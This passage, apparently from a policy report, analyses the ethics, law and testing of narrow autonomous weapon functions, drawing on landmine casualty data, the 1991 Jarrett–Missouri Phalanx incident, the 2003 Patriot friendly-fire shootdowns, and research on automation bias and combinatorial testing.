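2. People may use force to defend themselves against such attacks.
3. Only an autonomous weapon can respond in time.
4. Therefore, people may use an autonomous weapon against these attacks, as far as defence requires.

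The last clause limits the conclusion to force against the incoming object, for as long as such objects are likely to come, and does not permit searching for anything else. The third premise also needs checking in each case. The ICRC argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse its user from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a slower weapon under human control would stop the attack with less danger to civilians, the law may require the user to choose it. Calling a shot defensive does not lower the legal standard, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence".

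Armed forces can also partly create the need for speed that they use to justify autonomy. Sparrow expects the tempo of battle to rise until people cannot keep up in some kinds of combat, especially in the air. Once one country has weapons that need no human oversight, others will have a strong incentive to remove oversight too. This objection applies less to Trophy, because a rocket fired from close range gives a tank crew very little time whether or not either army owns an autonomous weapon.

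The necessity argument can easily be stretched from defence to attack. Shooting down a missile can lead to shooting the launcher that is about to fire the next one, then the radar that guides the launcher, and then to sending munitions to hunt for radars across a whole region. Each step protects someone, but the enemy has imposed no deadline on the hunt. The attackers could have started it an hour later or kept a person in charge of each strike. A useful test is where the time limit comes from. The necessity argument applies if it comes from an incoming projectile, but the attackers need a different justification if it comes from their own plan.

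Defence companies now promote what Devitt calls "kill chain acceleration", speeding up military action beyond the limits of human thought. Much of this speed is for gaining an advantage rather than surviving an attack. People may also confuse necessity with the safety of their own troops. The Blog of the APA cites Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, under which remotely piloted drones are justified in a just war because, like spears, guns and tanks before them, they move soldiers further from danger. This may be a good reason to use a weapon, but it applies to raids as much as to defence, so treating it as necessity drops the limits that made the necessity argument persuasive.

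Critics of autonomous weapons have also left room for defence. A 2015 open letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, whose author helped to publish the letter, reports that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. However, "offensive" describes a purpose, and a single weapon can serve several. A definition based on triggers, such as an object on course to hit the defender, would be much harder to interpret broadly.

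### Control and justification

Someone could accept all four arguments and still object that they show only that a weapon is controllable, not that using it is right. For example, a warship sailing to shell a city without just cause may carry a missile-defence gun. The gun's strikes would be foreseeable, aimed at objects whose status is stable, attributable to the captain and too fast for a person to make, but the crew would still be using it to support a crime.

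Limits may allow a commander to predict how many false engagements a weapon will make, but the commander still has to justify accepting that number. Sparrow considers an attacker who kills two civilians for every ten combatants when others typically kill three. If the attacker killed the two deliberately or negligently, the lower rate would be no defence, because each of them had a right not to be attacked.

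Defenders can concede, without losing much, that a controllable weapon can still be used wrongly, as a rifle can. Narrow limits can remove one objection to autonomous weapons, which is that users do not know what they are authorising. The usual questions about the cause of the war and the harm to civilians remain, as they do for any weapon.

### People as targets

The dignity objection is that it is wrong to let a machine select a human being for death, even if it selects only people whom soldiers could lawfully kill. Better sensors cannot resolve this objection, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

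Sparrow bases his version on Thomas Nagel's view that fighters must treat even their enemies as persons, and so must maintain some relationship with those they attack. If a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have decided whether that person should live or die. One obvious reply is that the machine is a tool, and the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. Sparrow thinks this may well be right for weapons with no agency of their own, but he argues that using a particular tool can itself be disrespectful. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because of what it expresses, which depends partly on shared social understandings. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill.

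Sparrow admits that this reliance on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like. Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that poison gas, napalm and other means that people regard as evil in themselves cause gratuitous suffering, but autonomous weapons need not. They also want the survey evidence examined critically before anyone treats it as decisive.

Their own version begins with why soldiers may kill one another. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked when they enlist, but that this permits attacks only by enemies who can bear moral duties and understand the value of a life. A machine has no life to lose, so it cannot understand that value. An enemy officer cannot pass the permission on to it, just as an accountant allowed to see a client's financial papers may not send them to another firm. Using the machine therefore wrongs its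 targets, however accurately it follows the laws of war. Sending trained dogs or children to kill would wrong the targets in the same way.

Skerker and colleagues grant that when a weapon is unsophisticated, the soldier does the killing and the weapon is only the means. Their objection would therefore apply to a sophisticated robot that carefully distinguishes fighters from civilians, but not to a crude sensor that fires at anything warm. Anyone who thinks the crude sensor is at least as bad needs another reason to object to it. The ICRC, which recommends banning all autonomous weapons that target people, whatever their sophistication, gives one. A person's legal protection can change within seconds, for instance when they surrender or are wounded, and a general target profile is unlikely to capture the signs. This argument rests on what can be foreseen and how stable a target's legal status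 is, and the ICRC's paper explicitly leaves ethical objections aside.

Critics and defenders both tend to treat weapons against objects more leniently than weapons against people. A missile has no one inside to disrespect, and its status as a target is stable. The distinction also has legal precedent. The ICRC notes that states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and that the bans on blinding lasers and on bullets that explode in the body left similar technology available against equipment. The treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain submunitions if, among other conditions, each can detect and engage a single target "object", which legal commentators read as referring to vehicles and equipment rather than people.

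Many military objects have people in them. A submunition that selects a tank will probably kill its crew, and a Harpy that dives on a radar may kill the operators. A defender could say that the machine selected the vehicle and not the people, but that distinction would matter little to the crew. If the dignity objection is sound, the important question is whether an object has people in or around it. The ICRC instead distinguishes between people and objects that are military by nature. Weapons that destroy incoming missiles and rockets are acceptable under either distinction, while anti-tank submunitions are acceptable only under the ICRC's.

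### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however much the technology improves. They argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons, even when they do what a good soldier would have done.

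The blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out the first objection. It holds that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because they could do so only if someone reduced moral judgement to a complete list of principles, which nobody can do. The claim that nobody can do this draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The post questions both premises, because machine learning systems can infer patterns from examples without anyone writing the principles down, and because confident claims about what artificial intelligence can never do have often proved wrong.

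A narrow function seems to avoid this dispute because it makes no moral judgement. Its trigger, "fast and on course to hit the ship", is a physical description. The crew makes the moral judgement when it decides that the gun should shoot at anything that fits that description, here and for now. But McDowell's point still matters, because a fixed trigger is also a code that a machine applies mechanically. An airliner that strays onto the wrong course is the sort of case he had in mind. Operating limits keep the weapon away from places where the code would give the wrong answer, and supervision allows someone to step in when it does. The function avoids the objection only as long as the crew's judgement covers the situations the weapon meets.

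The objection about reasons applies to weapons that choose. A gun has no reasons of its own, and the reasons that matter are those of the person who switched it on. Purves and colleagues do not count Phalanx among the autonomous weapons they have in mind. They also compare an ordinary landmine with an imaginary one that could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies only to the imaginary mine, because only that mine would choose whom to kill. Yet they accept that it would be morally better in one respect, because it would spare civilians. Their objection is a reason against using a weapon, but other reasons can outweigh it. Avoiding the objection also does little to show that a weapon is acceptable, since the ordinary landmine avoids it too.

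In a later paper with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note a weakness in the objection. A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Skerker and colleagues conclude that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, because only someone with that capacity can receive an enemy's permission to attack.

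They also distinguish three kinds of mistake, which helps to show who makes the moral judgement when a narrow weapon is used. A soldier can get the facts wrong, such as by taking a camera for a gun, weigh the moral considerations badly, or judge correctly but react too late. A missile-defence gun can get the facts wrong or react too late. If it shoots down an airliner because the ship's captain left it on in a busy strait, the captain made the moral mistake.

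### Is existing law enough?

Some writers see no need for special limits. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically much like sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into court. In each case, someone deputises an agent they do not directly control, and law and morality already regulate such relationships well. On this view, the only new difficulty is knowing what a robot can do, since giving it a task beyond its abilities would be irresponsible.

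American policy takes a related approach. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not direct control. A US delegation explained to the UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends has control but exercises little judgement, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). In other words, people can exercise judgement when they design and test the weapon. This is a good argument against the view that having a person approve each use of force is enough, and a well-designed narrow function is perhaps the best example of judgement exercised in advance.

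The ICRC's own reasoning gives this side some support, because the ICRC derives its limits mainly from existing rules and says that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to adopt many of them. If so, a state that followed the law carefully would keep its weapons' autonomous functions narrow without a new treaty. The ICRC replies that agreed limits would bring clarity because states disagree about which limits the existing rules imply. It adds that existing law does not answer every humanitarian and ethical question.

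MacIntosh's comparison is less helpful for narrow weapons than for sophisticated ones. A deputy such as a soldier on patrol can be trusted largely because they may notice that something is wrong and hold fire. A fixed trigger cannot do this, so the use of force depends entirely on the judgement of the person who activates the weapon.

In practice, the disagreement is about how far to trust the commander. A commander might have excellent evidence that every lorry crossing a stretch of desert in the next hour will be carrying enemy ammunition. An autonomous attack on the lorries might be permissible under existing law, because the commander can foresee the possible strikes and judge them. A rule that allowed only targets that are military by nature would forbid it. Those who think existing law is enough will see this as a pointless loss. Supporters of fixed limits can answer that commanders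 will often believe they have such evidence, and that some of them will be wrong.

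## When have simple triggers failed to prevent harm?

A fixed trigger cannot detect that it is about to hurt the wrong person, so limits on its use have to prevent this. Landmines have almost no such limits. In 1991 a ship's automatic gun fired at a decoy and hit a friendly battleship. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot, an air-defence missile system, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, even though people were supervising the system both times.

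### Landmines

Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity MAG. The figures come from an annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. About 84% of the casualties were civilians, and half of those civilians were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

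MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) attributes 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to improvised mines and 1,540 to factory-made anti-personnel mines. The total also includes people hurt by shells and bombs that failed to explode when they landed.

Two countries accounted for half of the 2025 casualties. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines in a continuing civil war, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than 50%, after the government fell at the end of 2024 and large numbers of civilians went home. Some of the soldiers who mined Syrian farmland may have been right that only fighters would cross it that month, but the mines were still active when civilians returned.

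Most of these mines did not malfunction. They responded correctly to their triggers, but no time limit stopped them working before civilians came back.

Amended Protocol II, the 1996 treaty protocol on mines, supplies a time limit for some of them. Its technical annex sets two standards for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance:

- **Self-destruction.** No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
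- **Self-deactivation.** Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, for instance when its battery runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 self-destructing mines that met their design standards, up to 1,000 could fail to destroy themselves within a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. Mud, cold or careless manufacture could make the real figures worse.

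Soldiers may hand-lay anti-personnel mines without these features, but generally only in a marked area that troops monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The protocol in effect lets armies replace a limit inside the weapon with a limit on its surroundings, and fences around minefields have often failed. The self-destruct rule also doesn't change the target profile, so during its 30 days a self-destructing mine is no better at distinguishing a soldier from a child than a mine that lasts for decades.

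Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. An explosive charge that a soldier sets off by hand while watching the target is not banned. The treaty therefore bans a way of triggering a weapon, which makes it an unusually direct precedent for rules on autonomous weapons.

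Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. Myanmar and Syria have not joined, so the recent rise in casualties is weak evidence of how well the ban works for its members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. After three other countries joined, the treaty had 162 members. Ukraine has not withdrawn but says it has suspended the treaty during the war with Russia. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls this suspension unlawful under the treaty's terms.

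The five governments cited the "security situation in our region". In *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), the Swedish defence research agency FOI found several causes for Finland's decision, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. The most important was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland is now moving to restart production and plans to make a million mines.

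These reasons concern what Russia might do, not any improvement in mines' ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Mines are militarily useful partly because they have no time limit and need no supervision, so they can hold ground for years without troops to feed or relieve. These properties are most useful to a country with a long border and few soldiers, but they also endanger its own farmers later. All five states remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so they must fence and monitor the minefields or use mines that destroy themselves.

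### The USS Jarrett and the USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces from the sea off Kuwait. The frigate Jarrett was nearby, with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to lure missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit Missouri.

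GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, from the US Defense Department's investigation of illnesses among Gulf War veterans, is the most official public account. It puts Jarrett two to three miles from Missouri. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship, most of which had lost so much energy that they bounced off, leaving dents. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

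GulfLINK places the incident during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) describes two separate alarms that day. During the real attack, before dawn, Jarrett was too far from the missile to fire. In the afternoon, after Gloucester had left, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up on shore and warned of a missile. Missouri launched chaff, which drifted down between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked onto it.

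Parken's sequence is more plausible, since it explains why Jarrett's gun didn't fire in the morning but did later. But he draws heavily on a military history blog for it, and GulfLINK's investigators had more direct access to people who were there. They mainly wanted to know whether the rounds contained depleted uranium, which may be why they spent little time on the order of events. In both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode, engaged chaff and hit a friendly ship.

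GulfLINK says that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason", while Parken mentions no fault. Chaff drifting on the wind should normally be too slow to meet Phalanx's conditions for firing. But the crew can adjust the speed limits, and neither account gives the settings or the radar's measurements. The chaff may have met the conditions, or the gun may have fired even though it didn't.

If the radar did measure something that fitted the profile, the gun would have worked as its designers intended and still engaged a false target. The profile describes how a missile moves, and chaff is designed to look like a worthwhile target on radar. Missouri's crew used chaff to mislead an Iraqi missile's radar, and it may have misled an American gun's radar as well. This could have happened without a fault on either ship, because each had a defence that made sense on its own and nobody had ruled out the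 two interacting.

Better recognition would not have removed all the danger to Missouri, because Phalanx's conditions for firing concern only the object in front of the gun, not what lies beyond it. If a real missile had flown between the two ships, firing at it would have been correct, but rounds that missed might still have hit Missouri. Preventing that requires limiting the directions in which the gun may fire and updating the limits as the ships move. The land version does something similar when it calculates safe firing zones from the flight paths of friendly aircraft.

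### Two Patriot shootdowns

An American Patriot battery fired a missile at a British Tornado shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The best public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

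Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The system classifies objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answer the radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq.

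The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. Patriot may have measured the Tornado's speed, height and angle of descent correctly, but the aircraft's path matched criteria meant for a different kind of target.

The radio query should have caught the mistake. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of reply, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but the Tornado did not answer, although Patriot's Mode 4 equipment was working. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the flight.

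Mode 1 was meant to provide another chance, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Most of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to get. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board calls this "autonomous operation", meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon was choosing targets by itself.

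The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the system showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

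The American and British investigations stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Americans had programmed, equipped or operated Patriot. It also criticised the route planned for returning aircraft and misleading instructions about flying without a working transponder. The British list is more useful for thinking about how to limit such systems. The failed transponder explains why Patriot received no reply, but a system that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility needs some way to cope when friendly equipment fails.

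Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the official summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. The centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

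The summary does not explain why the batteries mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Texas television station CBS 11, asked whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed. The public evidence therefore strongly suggests that an over-broad profile contributed to the Tornado shootdown, but it does not establish this for the F/A-18.

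The summary is clearer about how the people involved became convinced. With each matching report, the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Agreement is good evidence only when the observers' errors are independent. If three observers each make a mistake once in a hundred cases, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together once in a million. If the same feature of the aircraft's radar track misleads all of them, they may be wrong together almost as often as one is wrong alone. Two Patriot batteries tracking one aircraft with the same kind of radar and software are much closer to the second case, and the command centre relied on their reports.

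### Can a supervisor repair a faulty limit?

The Patriot cases cast doubt on human supervision as a remedy for a target profile that is too loose. Defenders of autonomous functions often propose this remedy, arguing that a person will be there to stop the machine if it mistakes an airliner for a missile. But in the Tornado's case, the battery's crew did more than supervise. They launched the missile themselves, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon system in the strict sense. People who can only veto a shot are unlikely to catch errors better than people who must approve it.

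The Patriot crew saw the symbol, sent the query, received no answer and confirmed that the track met the criteria. This check could not expose the mistake because it used the same criteria that had produced the wrong classification. To correct it, the crew needed other information, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft. That information would most likely have come through the communications equipment they were missing.

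Patriot crews also had little reason to doubt the system. They had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the board's words, and their training had not concentrated on false alarms. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which the crews did not face in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Under those conditions, even a rare misclassification was likely to involve a friendly aircraft eventually.

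Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automatic aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by asking 80 students to perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, while the rest had only the gauges. The aid was reliable most of the time, but the experimenters made it miss some events and give some wrong recommendations.

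When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. Students with the aid also often followed a wrong recommendation even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it. This second error is closer to the Tornado case, but the students had accurate evidence available and the Patriot crew had very little.

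The sample of 80 students was modest, and students in a laboratory may behave differently from soldiers who believe a missile is coming at them. But professional airline pilots also made both kinds of error in a simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes, which suggests that training and responsibility can help.

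For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice that some participants believed came from an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on a weapon's software might therefore make its operators more trusting without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

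Supervision by the Patriot crew might have worked under better conditions. The British board thought that better communications would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and the RAF commander who reviewed its findings also recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, but it would have been fatal if the symbol had been right. A crew can safely wait only if the system raises few false alarms or if they have another way to tell a false alarm from a real one, and both depend on limits that people must set before the emergency.

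Removing automation does not remove the problem, because people make the same mistake with little help from machines. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A supervisor with the authority to stop an attack may also be too confused to use it. According to the Navy's investigation, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

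Supervision therefore works best as an addition to a limit that is already sound. It can catch a mistake if the supervisor has information the weapon lacks and enough time to act on it. A warship's crew watching an airliner approach in clear daylight through an optical sensor might have both. The Patriot operators had a symbol on a screen, which gave them no information the weapon lacked, and too little time to act.

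### The dimensions that failed

| Dimension | Landmines | Jarrett's Phalanx | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target profile | Anyone heavy enough fits | Chaff may have fitted a profile meant for missiles | The criteria covered missiles from around the world and a descending aircraft |
| Area | Small for each mine, but civilians return to it | A friendly ship lay in the line of fire | Friendly aircraft crossed it on the way to their base |
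| Duration | Often decades | Automatic mode was on during an apparent false alarm | About a minute to decide, too short for the error to correct itself |
| Number of strikes | One per mine, but armies lay many | A short burst was enough | One missile was enough |
| Human supervision | None | Nobody stopped the burst in time | The crew approved the shot |

Self-destruction only limits how long a landmine stays active. During that time, a person can still set it off simply by being there, and the Ottawa Treaty's members decided that this problem was serious enough to justify a ban.

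In the Jarrett incident, the area limit was the clearest failure. People usually describe an area limit as a distance from the weapon. Phalanx is very narrow by that measure, but its rounds kept going past the chaff. The space a weapon can search and the space its ammunition can reach therefore need separate limits. The incident also shows that limiting the number of strikes does little when the first burst is the mistake.

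The Tornado shootdown shows that a profile can be too broad even when every condition in it is precise and measurable. Patriot's criteria might have caused no harm where no friendly aircraft flew, but near a busy air base some friendly aircraft met them. Whether a profile is narrow enough depends on what else is in the area, so a commander who moves a weapon has to check the profile again, even if the software hasn't changed.

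## What can testing show about a narrow function?

Before a commander switches on an autonomous weapon, someone needs evidence of how often it will fire at the wrong thing, and most of that evidence comes from tests. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them shows only that the weapon behaved correctly a certain number of times in the conditions tested. The value of that result depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble actual use. Narrow functions have a large advantage in both respects, though it is smaller than it first appears from the arithmetic.

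### From the laboratory to the field

Testing usually starts with the parts. Engineers feed known signals to a sensor, or run recognition software on recorded data, and compare the output with the right answer. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) compares this to testing an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test separately before testing them in flight as part of the whole aircraft.

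The second step matters because some faults arise only when parts interact. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, gives unpredictable interactions between subsystems as one reason nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operations. A part can also pass its check and then fail in use, as the British Tornado's transponder apparently did in 2003.

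Simulation models the whole system on a computer, so testers can try events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. For example, they can test whether a warship's gun would fire at a full airliner flying toward it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". It also requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. But a simulation includes only what programmers put into it. If nobody has considered that a missile-defence gun might shoot at drifting chaff, the simulation will probably leave chaff out, and the test won't reveal the problem.

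Live trials use real hardware in real weather, but they are expensive, so there are few of them. Safety staff must also clear the range of people and traffic first, which removes the airliners, fishing boats and bystanders that matter most for false engagements. If a gun destroys every target drone over an empty range, the trial shows that it can hit its intended targets but shows very little about whether it would avoid firing at anything else.

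In operational evaluation, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance, so good results at earlier stages cannot replace this evaluation. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The department's guidebook adds cases in which the design relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

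This stage could reveal a problem like the Patriot crews' trust in their equipment, but only if the exercise included a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder and nobody warned the crew. Even then, a crew in an exercise expects something to happen and knows that no real missile is coming, so the test doesn't closely reproduce a long, dull watch on which attention drifts.

Testing should also continue after the weapon enters service. US Directive 3000.09 requires further tests after changes to a system, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires monitoring for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests. Strictly, test results apply only to the version tested. Trials of Trophy against anti-tank rockets are weak evidence about the software that lets it shoot at drones. A crew that resets Phalanx's speed limits by hand has a slightly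 different weapon from the one tested, unless the testers tried those settings too.

The newest American guidance omits some complex systems and some simple ones. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature. The guidebook excludes "automatic systems without complex rules", which probably include the simplest guns, but the department's general rules on weapons testing still cover those systems.

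### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the developer or tester says a system will work as stated. For a ship's gun, it might include the speeds of incoming objects, wave height, rain intensity, distance from land and the number of other aircraft in view. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to "define the operational space", collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it.

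Sensible operating limits allow the weapon to act only inside the envelope, where there is test evidence. If testers worked only in open water but a captain may use automatic mode in a busy strait, the limits go beyond the evidence.

Test evidence doesn't extend beyond the tested envelope, because each trial samples only the conditions in which it was run. An engineer who wants to apply results from open water to a strait needs some reason to think that the differences don't matter, and the open-water trials can't provide it. There often is such a reason for conditions between two tested points. If a radar measures speed equally well in light rain and in heavy rain, it will very likely do so in moderate rain. There is no comparable reason to expect the same in a tropical storm.

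Using test results to infer how a function will behave in untested conditions is safest for simple triggers, whose behaviour changes gradually or at a known threshold. It is much riskier for image recognition based on machine learning. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), such systems make mistakes that a human never would, so people are poor at guessing where the mistakes will occur.

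The same ICRC paper distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, knowing how a system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, knowing the outcome. Tests of a simple gun can come close to establishing the first but not the second, because the surroundings trigger the weapon and laboratory tests cannot show what it will encounter. The ICRC concludes that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, but that constraints on the task, area, time and environment can make the consequences more predictable.

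In 2003, Patriot crews were working in conditions that their procedures did not suit. Commanders might have recognized the problem before the first sortie if they had been given an operating envelope that specified how much friendly air traffic the system could handle.

A crew can keep a system within its performance envelope only if they can tell when it is leaving it, so one question in the manual is whether users can interpret the system's actions "when the system exits the expected performance envelope". A ship's crew can use a condition such as "waves below three metres", but not "background clutter similar to the test range", because nobody on board can measure that similarity. A separate automatic monitor sometimes could.

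### Too many combinations

Conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so testers would like to try every combination. Suppose four environmental features matter, such as waves, rain, light and air traffic, and testers choose four levels of each. There are then 4⁴, or 256, combinations. With ten features, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. At one trial an hour, day and night, testing all the combinations would take less than eleven days for four features and about 120 years for ten.

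Ease of testing is a strong practical argument for simple triggers. The colour of a boat cannot affect a gun that relies only on radar, so testers don't need to vary it. If the decision to fire also depends on a camera, then colour, shadow, glare and camouflage may all matter, and each additional feature with four levels quadruples the number of combinations of test conditions.

Testers can reduce the number with combinatorial designs. The most common kind, pairwise testing, tries every pair of levels at least once without trying every full combination. Three features with two levels each have eight combinations, but four trials are enough to include every pair:

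| Trial | Sea | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Day | Clear |
| 2 | Calm | Night | Rain |
| 3 | Rough | Day | Rain |
| 4 | Rough | Night | Clear |

The trials pair each kind of sea with each kind of light and each kind of weather, and each kind of light with each kind of weather. The reduction in trials grows quickly as features are added. For four features with four levels each, 16 trials can cover every pair of levels, compared with 256 for every combination. Ten such features have 720 pairs of levels, and each trial covers 45 of them. A set of 28 well-chosen trials can cover all the pairs, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million.

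Pairwise testing assumes that no failure requires more than two conditions at once. The table includes no test on a rough, rainy night, so a fault that needs all three conditions would go unnoticed. The method also assumes that the testers chose the right features and levels, and that a fault occurs whenever its conditions are present. If a fault occurs only once in a thousand times under those conditions, a single trial of the right combination will usually not reveal it.

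The Tornado shootdown casts some doubt on the first assumption. It combined a descent that matched the criteria for a missile, a failed transponder, missing codes and poor communications. A pairwise design covering these four conditions would have tested every pair, but not necessarily all four together.

Testers can instead cover every group of three or four conditions. With ten features at four levels each, groups of three need at least 64 trials and groups of four at least 256. The Department of Defense's manual recommends combinatorial testing and defines its aim as testing "all possible interactions of input parameters". Taken literally, that would require testing all of the million or so combinations, so in practice testers have to decide how large a group of conditions is worth covering. The right size depends on how the weapon fails, which they don't yet know when they choose it.

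### What a clean record proves

Coverage describes which conditions testers try. They need many more trials to find out how often a weapon fails in those conditions.

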